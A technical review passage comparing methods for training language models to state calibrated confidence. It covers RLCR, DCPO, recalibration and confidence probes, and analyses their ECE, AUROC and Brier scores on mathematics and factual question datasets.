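Damani and colleagues found that the mathematics-trained model's comments on its own uncertainty were generic and rarely referred to particular steps of the solution, so they trained a second version with a short warm-up. They took the base model's solutions to 500 problems and asked DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, to go through each one step by step and point out anything doubtful. They fine-tuned the base model on the solutions with these analyses attached, then applied RLCR as before. DeepSeek-R1 supplied no confidence scores, so the model still had to learn those through the reward.

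| Model | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Other subjects: accuracy | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Same model, one line added to the prompt | 72.5% | 0.09 | 49.8% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The warmed-up model had the lowest ECE of any method tested, both on mathematics and on the other subjects, but its accuracy outside mathematics was seven points below that of plain RLCR. The researchers first suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases older knowledge. When they read the outputs, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field.

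With an added prompt instruction not to insert arbitrary numbers when the question had nothing to do with mathematics, the model's accuracy rose from 43.8% to 49.8%, recovering six of the seven missing points. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the model.

The habit probably comes from the training set, where every Big-Math problem had a numerical answer. Only a number in the answer field could earn the reward for correctness, so nothing in training separated "give the answer" from "give a number". Damani and colleagues blame formatting biases learned during reinforcement learning on mathematics, but the 500 fine-tuning examples must also have contributed somehow, because plain RLCR trained on the same 15,000 problems and they saw the fault only in the warmed-up model. Damani and colleagues suggest training on more varied subjects or penalizing the model for drifting too far from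 its starting point, but they did not try either.

The fault also made the calibration scores look better. Plain RLCR answered 90% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.34. Because its ECE was so far above its 10% error rate, it must have been mainly underconfident. The warmed-up model answered only 78% correctly but had a lower ECE of 0.25. Clerical errors bring an underconfident model's accuracy down toward its stated confidence, so they probably account for part of this improvement.

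The misplaced numbers may also have improved discrimination. AUROC on the other subjects fell from 0.66 to 0.62 once the added line had removed many of them. Low confidence in those answers would explain this if it was common, since an answer of "7" to a question about a person is easy to doubt.

The fairer estimate of the warm-up's effect is therefore an ECE of 0.21 at 49.8% accuracy. This is still better than plain RLCR's 0.25, and better than the score of about 0.27 that a constant confidence would get if the model's accuracy on each dataset was similar to plain RLCR's. The gain in AUROC over plain RLCR shrinks to 0.02. So a habit unrelated to confidence carried over from mathematics along with the calibration, which would not have been visible from ECE alone.

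### From competition problems to SimpleQA

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiayun Wu and colleagues, reports a more extreme test. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and then evaluated it on SimpleQA, where it answers almost no questions correctly.

Their reward, derived from users' thresholds for accepting an answer, is equivalent to RLCR's. They settled on it after a more literal approach failed. In that approach, the prompt gave a threshold t for how confident the model had to be to answer. A right answer earned 1, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −t/(1 − t). The trained model declined about equally often whatever the threshold. It declined too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers aren't penalized and declining can never earn more than answering. In the version they settled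 on, the model always answers and writes its confidence, and a program then applies the user's threshold.

Wu and colleagues report a smoothed version of ECE, which averages over nearby confidence values instead of using fixed bins. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, training with the confidence reward lowered smoothed ECE from 0.632 to 0.177 and raised AUROC from 0.715 to 0.902. Training on correctness alone lowered smoothed ECE only to 0.560 and raised AUROC only to 0.786, so most of the improvement on mathematics came from the confidence reward.

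The mathematics-trained model was tested on SimpleQA without further training and with the same output format. It was compared with much larger models from 2025, which were simply asked to state their confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence reward on mathematics | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.704 |
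| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.436 | 0.556 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.664 |
| GLM-4.6 | 20.6% | 0.377 | 0.310 | 0.739 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.783 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.178 | 0.838 |

According to the abstract, the small model's calibration error is on par with that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is true of Gemini, but Grok-4's error was a third lower and GPT-5's was almost four fifths lower.

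Matching Gemini here is also a modest result, because a model that is right 6% of the time could score a near-perfect ECE, and a Brier score of about 0.055, by writing 0.06 after every answer. Wu and colleagues argue that judging one's own answers is hardest at around 50% accuracy and fairly easy for very weak or very strong models. By that argument, SimpleQA should have been an easy test of calibration for their model. Since so few of its answers were right, almost all of its calibration error must be overconfidence, and its average confidence must have been between 0.40 and 0.52. Training on mathematics lowered that average from at least 0.76 but left it far above the model's accuracy.

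The ranking of answers improved more convincingly, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues put most weight on a related measure, which they call SNR gain (SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio). It compares the ratio of right to wrong answers when the model can decline with the ratio when it always answers, averaging over thresholds from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence q survives every threshold up to q, so it counts with weight q in the average. The measure then reduces to

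SNR gain = ln(average confidence in right answers ÷ average confidence in wrong answers).

On SimpleQA this rose from 0.066 to 0.411. Before training, the model's confidence was about 7% higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and afterwards it was about 51% higher. The difference was about 65% for GPT-5 and 16% for Grok-4. The small model produced 16 wrong answers for each right one when it always answered, and about 11 when the program could discard answers. This is an improvement, but few people would want to use a model that is wrong so often.

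The SimpleQA results don't include the written confidence of a model trained on correctness alone. That training raised AUROC by 0.07 on BeyondAIME, so some of the gain on SimpleQA may also come from mathematics training in general rather than from the confidence reward.

Wu and colleagues also took confidence from the critic in the run that rewarded only correctness. The critic is a second network that estimates the expected reward during reinforcement learning. On BeyondAIME, it was much better calibrated than the written confidence (0.061 compared with 0.177). On SimpleQA, it was much worse calibrated (0.665 compared with 0.459), although its AUROC was slightly higher. A developer who chose between the two methods using only mathematics tests would therefore have picked the one that was worse calibrated on factual questions.

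Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a transferable "meta-skill" that does not depend on factual knowledge. Their results support this fairly well for ranking answers by confidence, but poorly for matching the level of confidence to accuracy, which is what calibration usually means.

### Separate signals for reasoning and confidence

RLCR and the method of Wu and colleagues both give one reward to the whole output, so a badly chosen confidence level also affects how the model learns to reason. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that this shared reward harms accuracy. Their method, DCPO, trains the reasoning and the confidence on different signals.

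For each question, the model writes eight responses, each with its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer earn a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for the confidence is the negative of its distance from a target, which lies halfway between the correctness of that answer (1 or 0) and the share of the eight answers that were right. If five of the eight were right, the target is 0.81 after a right answer and 0.31 after a wrong one. The program compares each reward with the others in the group of eight, then uses the correctness reward to update only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward to update only the confidence tokens.

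The share of right answers in the group makes the target less noisy than a single right-or-wrong result. But the penalty is the absolute distance from the target, not the squared distance, so the reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and 70% of its group is right. The target is then 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.35 if it is wrong. Stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21, while stating 0.85 gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the model does best by overstating its confidence. The paper's proof that DCPO gives calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward that Ma and colleagues used.

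Using only the group's share as the target would remove this distortion, since the best report would then be 0.7. But in practice that version did worse, with an average ECE of 0.209 on five mathematics tests, compared with 0.128 for the mixed target.

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration in an overconfident model, but they hold accuracy fixed when working out how to improve calibration. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so making them more likely raises the model's average confidence, which is already too high. But it also raises accuracy, which by itself narrows the gap between the two. Average confidence can't rise faster than accuracy along the direction that most improves accuracy, so with a squared-error penalty the conflict disappears once the change in accuracy is included.

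The experiments give the claim some support. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on the five mathematics tests was 60.8% for DCPO, 60.4% for training on correctness alone and 56.5% for RLCR. But the correctness-only model's accuracy fell to 57.4% when it was also prompted to give a confidence, as RLCR is, so most of RLCR's apparent loss could come from the prompt. Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss on mathematics (72.7% for RLCR and 72.9% for RLVR). DCPO's average ECE was only slightly lower than RLCR's (0.128 compared with 0.139).

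None of DCPO's tests shows whether its calibration carries over to a new subject. Ma and colleagues trained on the DeepScaler collection of mathematics problems and tested on MATH-500 and two years each of the AIME and AMC competitions. For their programming results, they trained separate models on programming problems. They claim generalization only across model families and sizes. They repeated the mathematics training on Llama 3.1 8B, where ECE on MATH-500 fell from 0.481 to 0.203, and on Qwen3-14B, where ECE on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.476 to 0.211.

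It is hard to predict how a DCPO model would do on trivia or science. When Damani and colleagues took a finished RLVR model and trained only the text after the answer, the model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on new datasets. DCPO also keeps the confidence reward away from the reasoning, which might limit transfer in the same way. Unlike that experiment, it trains the answers and the confidence together, which may help. Running the existing mathematics-trained models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA would test this with little compute.

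## When the new questions are much easier or harder

After training on HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an average ECE of 0.21 on new datasets, but its ECE varied widely between them. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA, close to the in-domain figure, and 0.34 on SimpleQA. Damani and colleagues' separate results for all six datasets suggest that this is because the model's average confidence stays near 60% whether the questions are easy or hard.

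### How far average confidence moves

The published tables don't include average confidence, but it can be estimated from accuracy and ECE. Average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE if a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, and accuracy minus ECE if it is underconfident at every level. On SimpleQA, for example, the estimate is 0.12 + 0.34 = 0.46. The last column below gives these estimates, which Damani and colleagues don't report.

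| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Assumed error | Implied average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | overconfident | 0.46 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.16 | overconfident | 0.58 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.19 | overconfident | 0.64 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | either | 0.55 or 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | underconfident | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | underconfident | 0.61 |

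Accuracy rises by 79 points from the top of the table to the bottom, while implied confidence stays between 0.46 and 0.67. In a linear fit to the six datasets, confidence rises by about 2 points for every 10 points of accuracy, and this trend nearly disappears without SimpleQA. The model's accuracy on GSM8K's school problems is nearly twice its accuracy on MATH-500's competition problems, but its implied confidence differs by only 2 points. The good result on TriviaQA may therefore be due in large part to luck, since the model's accuracy there, 61%, happens to fall within its usual range of confidence.

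The direction of the errors is an assumption. On CommonsenseQA the error must be mostly underconfidence, since ECE is far above the 8.7% error rate. On SimpleQA it must be mostly overconfidence, since ECE is far above the 12.1% accuracy. For the other datasets, the assumed direction is only more plausible than the opposite. If some errors run the other way, they add to ECE but cancel in the average, so the true average confidence is closer to accuracy than the table shows.

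Some of the model's overconfidence and underconfidence probably cancel out. Damani and colleagues plot confidence histograms that pool the six new datasets, and they describe a "healthy spread" of confidence over the full range from 0 to 1. This is consistent with a stable average, because confidence can vary widely within each dataset while the datasets' averages stay close together. But a model that uses the full range is probably overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, some answers at 0.98 confidence may be right only 93% of the time. If a third of the answers there were overconfident by 0.05, the true average confidence would be 0.65 instead of 0.61, which would not change the overall pattern much.

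The same calculation for the RLCR model trained on Big-Math gives an implied average confidence of 0.66 on SimpleQA, where the model gets 12% of the questions right, and 0.56 on CommonsenseQA, where it gets 90% right. The model therefore seems to be more confident, on average, on the dataset where it is much less accurate. Someone who gave it both kinds of question and checked only its least confident answers would check too many answers to the easy questions.

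Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured average confidence directly in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems, then tested it on MATH-500 and MinervaMath, which is much harder for the model. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Confidence therefore fell about a quarter as much as accuracy, close to the one fifth implied by the six datasets above. The training and both tests were all mathematics, so a change in difficulty can cause the problem without a change of subject.

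### Why the level is hard to shift

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence scores that models give before reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence score below 0.5, and the scores were concentrated on a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes. Wang and colleagues show that the push toward a number equals the probability of writing it, multiplied by the difference between its expected reward and the model's average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 99% of the time and 0.3 the other 1%. The expected squared error is 0.63 for 0.95 and 0.21 for 0.3, so 0.3 is much better. But the push toward it is only about 0.01 × 0.42 = 0.004. If the model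 wrote each number half the time, the push would be 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.11, about 25 times as strong.

During their RLCR run, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few different confidence values for each question. They conclude that the model mostly changed how often it gave each of those values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

This explanation fits Qwen3-8B better than the Qwen2.5-7B base model in the main HotpotQA experiment. After RLCR, the Qwen2.5 model's confidences on HotpotQA ranged across the whole scale, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, and its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.69. Yet its average confidence barely changed between new datasets. Another likely reason is that all its training questions came from HotpotQA. It could earn a high reward by learning which HotpotQA questions were harder than others, without learning how hard HotpotQA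 is compared with other datasets.

### What the stated confidence adds to a constant

The implied averages are all fairly close to 0.6, so a natural comparison is a model that gives a confidence of 0.6 after every answer. At accuracy a, its Brier score is 0.36 − 0.2a. The table also shows a more demanding baseline, a constant confidence equal to the model's actual accuracy on each dataset.

| Dataset | RLCR Brier score | Constant 0.6 | Constant equal to accuracy | RLCR AUROC |
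| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

RLCR scores better than a constant confidence of 0.6 on every dataset, but on GPQA and CommonsenseQA the difference is about 0.01, too small to be meaningful. On GPQA the model's confidence also separates correct answers from incorrect ones at best slightly, since the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.60.

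The largest gain is on SimpleQA, where the improvement over 0.6 comes from lower average confidence rather than from telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that wrote 0.46 after every SimpleQA answer would have a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than RLCR's 0.24. The lower average suggests that the model picked up some sign that these questions were obscure, but it didn't lower its confidence nearly enough.

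Differences in confidence between individual answers help on TriviaQA, MATH-500 and GSM8K. RLCR scores 0.20, 0.25 and 0.14 on these datasets. Giving every answer in a dataset the same confidence, equal to the implied average (the higher of the two for TriviaQA), would score 0.24, 0.28 and 0.16.

CommonsenseQA looks odd, because an AUROC of 0.73 brings almost no gain in Brier score. The full formula for the Brier score explains this. If m is average confidence, v is the variance of confidence, and d is how much higher average confidence is for right answers than for wrong ones, then

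Brier score = a(1 − a) + (m − a)² + v − 2a(1 − a)d.

The first two terms are the score from always reporting confidence m. Varying the confidence subtracts v from that score and adds 2a(1 − a)d. Since a(1 − a) is 0.24 on TriviaQA and 0.08 on CommonsenseQA, the same gap d adds a third as much on CommonsenseQA. A model that spreads its confidence equally widely on both datasets can therefore beat the constant score on TriviaQA but only match it on CommonsenseQA.

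RLCR clearly beats the more demanding baseline only on TriviaQA. On the other five datasets, using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer works about as well as the confidence the model states, or better.

### Easy questions flatter a confident model

On ECE alone, the confidence reward appears harmful on CommonsenseQA, where RLVR scored 0.09 and RLCR 0.30, because RLVR's uniformly high confidence suits an easy dataset. Damani and colleagues report that RLVR's confidence is 85–100% on every dataset. Its AUROC on CommonsenseQA was 0.50, no better than chance, and the same high confidence gave it an ECE of 0.60 on GPQA and 0.88 on SimpleQA.

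The untrained model is a more extreme case, with an ECE of 0.00 on CommonsenseQA and 0.81 on SimpleQA. A score of 0.00 on 1,220 questions is plausible only if nearly all the confidences fall into a single bin whose average confidence happens to match the accuracy. Low confidence can also match the accuracy by chance, as it did for a separate classifier with an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA and 0.42 on CommonsenseQA.

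*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) found the same effect in eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of which Shen had trained to state confidence. The models were tested on ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tests. Larger models had lower ECE mainly because their accuracy was closer to that fixed level of confidence. Gemma 3 12B, for example, was 89% accurate on ARC-Challenge with an ECE of only 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.51.

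High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good Brier score, though. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy had a worse Brier score than a calibrated random baseline.

### Confidence in rival answers

Overconfidence on hard questions can be detected without an answer key. On new datasets, the RLCR model's average confidences in rival answers to the same question tended to add up to more than 1, although at most one of those answers could be correct.

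Confidence that barely changes would produce this pattern. Suppose the model doesn't know who won an award and gives three different names in repeated attempts, each with a confidence of 0.46. Those confidences add up to 1.38. At most one name can be right, so a total above 1 means the model is overconfident, whatever the correct answer is.

The check can detect overconfidence but not underconfidence, because a sum below 1 may be reasonable if the right answer is not among those sampled. It also misses a model that gives the same wrong answer every time with a confidence of 0.9. Scaling the confidences down whenever they add up to more than 1 could partly correct overconfidence without labels, but Damani and colleagues use the sums only to measure consistency and do not test this repair.

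### Repairing the level with labelled examples

A developer who has some marked answers from the new subject can correct the confidences after training, which is called recalibration. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each confidence q to its log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), multiplies by one fitted number, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability.

Correcting the model's average confidence takes few labels, because it mainly requires estimating the model's accuracy. With 50 graded SimpleQA answers and a true accuracy of 12%, the standard error of that estimate is about 5 points. The RLCR model's calibration error on SimpleQA is 34 points, so correcting its confidence with even a rough estimate would remove most of the error.

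But the correction has to come from the dataset it is applied to. Going by the implied averages, a typical SimpleQA answer needs its log-odds lowered by 1.8, which takes its confidence from 0.46 to 0.12. A typical CommonsenseQA answer needs its log-odds raised by 1.9, which takes its confidence from 0.61 to 0.91. Applying the CommonsenseQA correction to SimpleQA would raise confidence from 0.46 to 0.85 and more than double the error.

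Labels can't improve the ranking in this way. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so any strictly increasing correction leaves it unchanged. Shen proves that the same holds for the trade-off between how many answers a system accepts and how many of those are wrong. If a right answer and a wrong answer both have a confidence of 0.7, they get the same corrected confidence however many labels the developer collects.

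He tested this by fitting Platt scaling on 200 questions from each of his two tests. These are some of the results on the remaining questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC-Challenge | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, ARC-Challenge | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
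| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

The two smallest models end up with excellent ECE, but their confidence scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, much like a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence. In the last row, there was almost no error to correct, and the correction made ECE slightly worse.

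Shen also tried temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides the log-odds by a single number without adding a constant. It can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so it can't calibrate a model that always states more than 0.5 and is right less than half the time. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and test ran into this limit. The method would also do little for RLCR on SimpleQA, where a typical confidence of 0.46 is already close to 0.5 and needs to fall to 0.12.

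To test how useful recalibration is in practice, Shen looked for a confidence threshold above which he could guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no more than 20% of answers were wrong. He found one for only three of the 22 combinations. Two were on ARC-Challenge, where Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 7B were already wrong only 8% and 12% of the time. The threshold kept nearly all of their answers, so the guarantee depended little on the stated confidence. The third was Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, where discarding the less confident answers, more than half of the total, cut the error rate from about 22% to 14%. No combination met a limit of 10%, partly because 200 questions are too few for such a strict guarantee.

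RLCR models rank their answers better than most of these models do, so they should gain more from recalibration. By the Brier formula above, removing the gap between average confidence and accuracy would lower the HotpotQA-trained model's average Brier score on the six new datasets from 0.21 to about 0.16. But giving every answer in a dataset the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset, would score 0.17. Once the developer knows the accuracy, the model's judgments about individual answers seem to lower the score by only another 0.01 or 0.02 on average, mostly on TriviaQA and mathematics.

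### Carrying a correction to another benchmark

Several groups have tested whether a correction fitted on one dataset works on another. Shen chose thresholds on ARC-Challenge for a 20% error limit and applied them to TruthfulQA, where all five models exceeded the limit by 1 to 31 points. Adjusting the confidences separately for each test brought Gemma 3 12B from 13 points over the limit to 1 point over, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed about 30 points over because its confidence contained so little information. A correction shared by all models on a test gave an average ECE of 0.155, hardly better than the 0.157 from a single correction shared across all models and tests. A separate correction for each model and test reduced ECE to 0.072.

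Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, ran a fuller set of transfer tests with Qwen3-8B. They asked the model in a separate step whether its answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to "True" (rather than "False") instead of verbalized confidence. Their simplest correction, histogram binning, sorts these scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. They used four benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and PopQA (short factual questions). The table shows Brier scores for three of them.

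| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU (83% accuracy) | Tested on TriviaQA (62%) | Tested on PopQA (21%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.259 | 0.464 |
| TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.209 | 0.242 |
| PopQA | 0.439 | 0.319 | 0.148 |

Each correction works best on its own benchmark. Accuracy on MMLU and PopQA differs by 62 points, and applying either benchmark's correction to the other is worse than applying none. TriviaQA lies between them in accuracy, and its correction helps on both. Difficulty seems to matter more than format here, since TriviaQA and PopQA both ask for short answers, yet the PopQA correction makes calibration on TriviaQA slightly worse.

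Fedorova and colleagues also fitted corrections that depend on the model's written reasoning. Another model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or treats two answers as plausible. These corrections transferred much better, improving on the uncorrected Brier score in 11 of the 12 transfers between benchmarks, compared with 7 for histogram binning. From MMLU to PopQA, the Brier score was 0.245 instead of 0.464. Shen's proof doesn't limit these corrections, because they use information beyond the original score and can change the order of the answers.

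Even so, a constant confidence of 0.21 would have a Brier score of 0.166 on PopQA. Among the reasoning-based corrections from other benchmarks, only the one from TriviaQA did better (0.159). A developer with 50 marked PopQA answers could expect a score of about 0.17 by estimating the model's accuracy and using that as the confidence for every answer.

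## Reward training compared with separate predictors and supervised fine-tuning

Instead of recalibrating, which adjusts the confidence number a model has already written, a developer can train a confidence predictor, a separate classifier or probe that estimates whether each answer is right. This doesn't change the model's answers and needs only ordinary labelled examples. Predictors often match reward training, and sometimes beat it, on questions like those in training. But on new subjects they are usually worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and their average confidence can be far too high or far too low.

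### Training a predictor

Damani and colleagues built three predictors for the Qwen2.5-7B model they had trained with RLVR. They collected the model's answers to training questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and used the results as labelled examples.

Two of the predictors are classifiers that start from the 7B base model. Each takes the question and the RLVR model's reasoning and answer, and outputs a number f between 0 and 1. The cross-entropy classifier minimizes −ln(f) for right answers and −ln(1 − f) for wrong ones. The Brier classifier minimizes the squared difference between f and correctness. Either one requires training and running a second large model.

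The linear probe takes much less compute. It takes the activations of the RLVR model's final layer (the list of numbers the layer computes from the question and answer), multiplies each by a fitted weight, and converts the sum to a probability.

Cross-entropy is the logarithmic reward with its sign reversed, and squared error is RLCR's penalty, so predictors and reward-trained models both score best by giving the true chance that the answer is right. But a classifier trains on a fixed set of answers, and its training can compute exactly how a small change in f would change the error. An RLCR model learns by sampling different confidence numbers and shifting toward those that get more reward, while its answers are also changing.

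These are the results after training on HotpotQA. "Answer probability" is the average probability that the RLVR model gave to the tokens of its answer.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: Brier score | Other sets: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Brier classifier | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
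| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The classifiers are only slightly behind RLCR on HotpotQA, but on the six other datasets they lose a good part of their ability to rank answers, while RLCR keeps nearly all of its ability. The RLVR model correctly answered 46% of the held-out questions with missing paragraphs. Using 0.46 as the confidence for every answer would give an average ECE of 0.24 and an average Brier score of 0.25 on the other datasets. The cross-entropy classifier does no better than this constant, and the other two predictors do worse.

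Answer probability has the highest AUROC on HotpotQA but a very poor ECE. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually commits to an answer during its reasoning, so it is almost certain of the answer tokens when it writes them. The high AUROC also doesn't carry over reliably to new datasets. It is 0.79 on MATH-500 but 0.42 on SimpleQA, which is worse than chance.

After training on Big-Math, the classifiers beat RLCR at ranking mathematics answers, but they lose more outside mathematics.

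| Source of confidence | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: Brier score | Other subjects: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy classifier | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Brier classifier | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Linear probe | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

By these averages, the Brier classifier is almost as good as RLCR on other subjects. But a constant confidence of 0.69, the RLVR model's accuracy on held-out Big-Math problems, would do as well as either. So after mathematics training, neither method shows useful transfer of the overall level of confidence.

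### Opposite errors on SimpleQA

One dataset, SimpleQA, distorts the comparison in both experiments. After HotpotQA training, it accounts for all of RLCR's lead in average ECE over the cross-entropy classifier. Without it, the classifier's average is 0.156 and RLCR's is 0.182, though RLCR still ranks answers much better (an average AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.60). After Big-Math training, SimpleQA instead favors the Brier classifier, which has an ECE of 0.11 on it, compared with 0.54 for RLCR. Their averages are close only because of this dataset, and without it RLCR's is much lower, at 0.180 compared with 0.305.

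The separate results after HotpotQA training show how much the predictors disagree.

| Dataset | RLVR accuracy | Cross-entropy classifier ECE | Brier classifier ECE | Linear probe ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
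| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The Brier classifier has an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA, the best of any method on that dataset, but 0.63 on GSM8K. Since only 20% of the GSM8K answers are wrong, an error that large must be mostly underconfidence, with an average confidence of roughly 0.17. The same reasoning points to underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, but the figures for TriviaQA, GPQA and MATH-500 would fit overconfidence just as well. The simplest explanation for all six results is that the classifier gives low confidence to most unfamiliar questions, which happens to suit SimpleQA because few answers there are correct.

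The training questions with no useful paragraph may have taught it that an answer without supporting text is probably wrong, which would lower its confidence on most of the new questions. The probe's results fit this explanation too, since its average confidence on CommonsenseQA must have been about 0.10, although 91% of the answers were right.

The cross-entropy classifier doesn't fit this pattern. It started from the same base model as the Brier classifier, was trained on the same RLVR model's answers, and scored almost the same on HotpotQA. But on SimpleQA its average confidence was about 0.76, compared with at most 0.18 for the Brier classifier. Predictors that perform similarly in-domain can therefore make opposite errors elsewhere, because the training questions don't determine how a predictor should treat questions unlike them. It isn't clear whether the difference came from the choice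 of loss or from chance variation in training, since there is only one published result for each classifier.

### A probe trained on trivia

Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their logarithmic reward with a more flexible probe, a small neural network that takes the activations of the 24th layer of Llama 3 8B as input. They trained both on TriviaQA.

| Test set | Probe: ECE | Reward: ECE | Probe: AUROC | Reward: AUROC |
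| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.817 | 0.859 |
| MedQA | 0.210 | 0.115 | 0.551 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.482 | 0.293 | 0.537 | 0.639 |

On trivia, the two had almost the same ECE. On both new datasets the probe was clearly worse, and its AUROC was close to chance. The untrained model's written confidence had an ECE of 0.282 on CommonsenseQA, so replacing it with the probe's estimate made calibration much worse. The probe's error there was mostly underconfidence, since its ECE of 0.482 was well above the 29% error rate. A constant confidence of 0.59, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA when it gave only an answer, would have had an ECE of about 0.09 on MedQA and 0.12 on CommonsenseQA.

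This was hard to predict from in-domain tests. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA comparison on four other models, the probe had a lower ECE than reward training every time, with the largest gap on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (0.019 versus 0.148). Reward training had the higher AUROC on three of the four.

They also tried a method that needs no training. The model reasons through a question ten times, and the similarity of the ten outputs is used as the confidence. On TriviaQA this had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.82, so it ranked answers as well as the probe did. It has no training domain, so it may be worth trying on new subjects, but they reported it only on TriviaQA.

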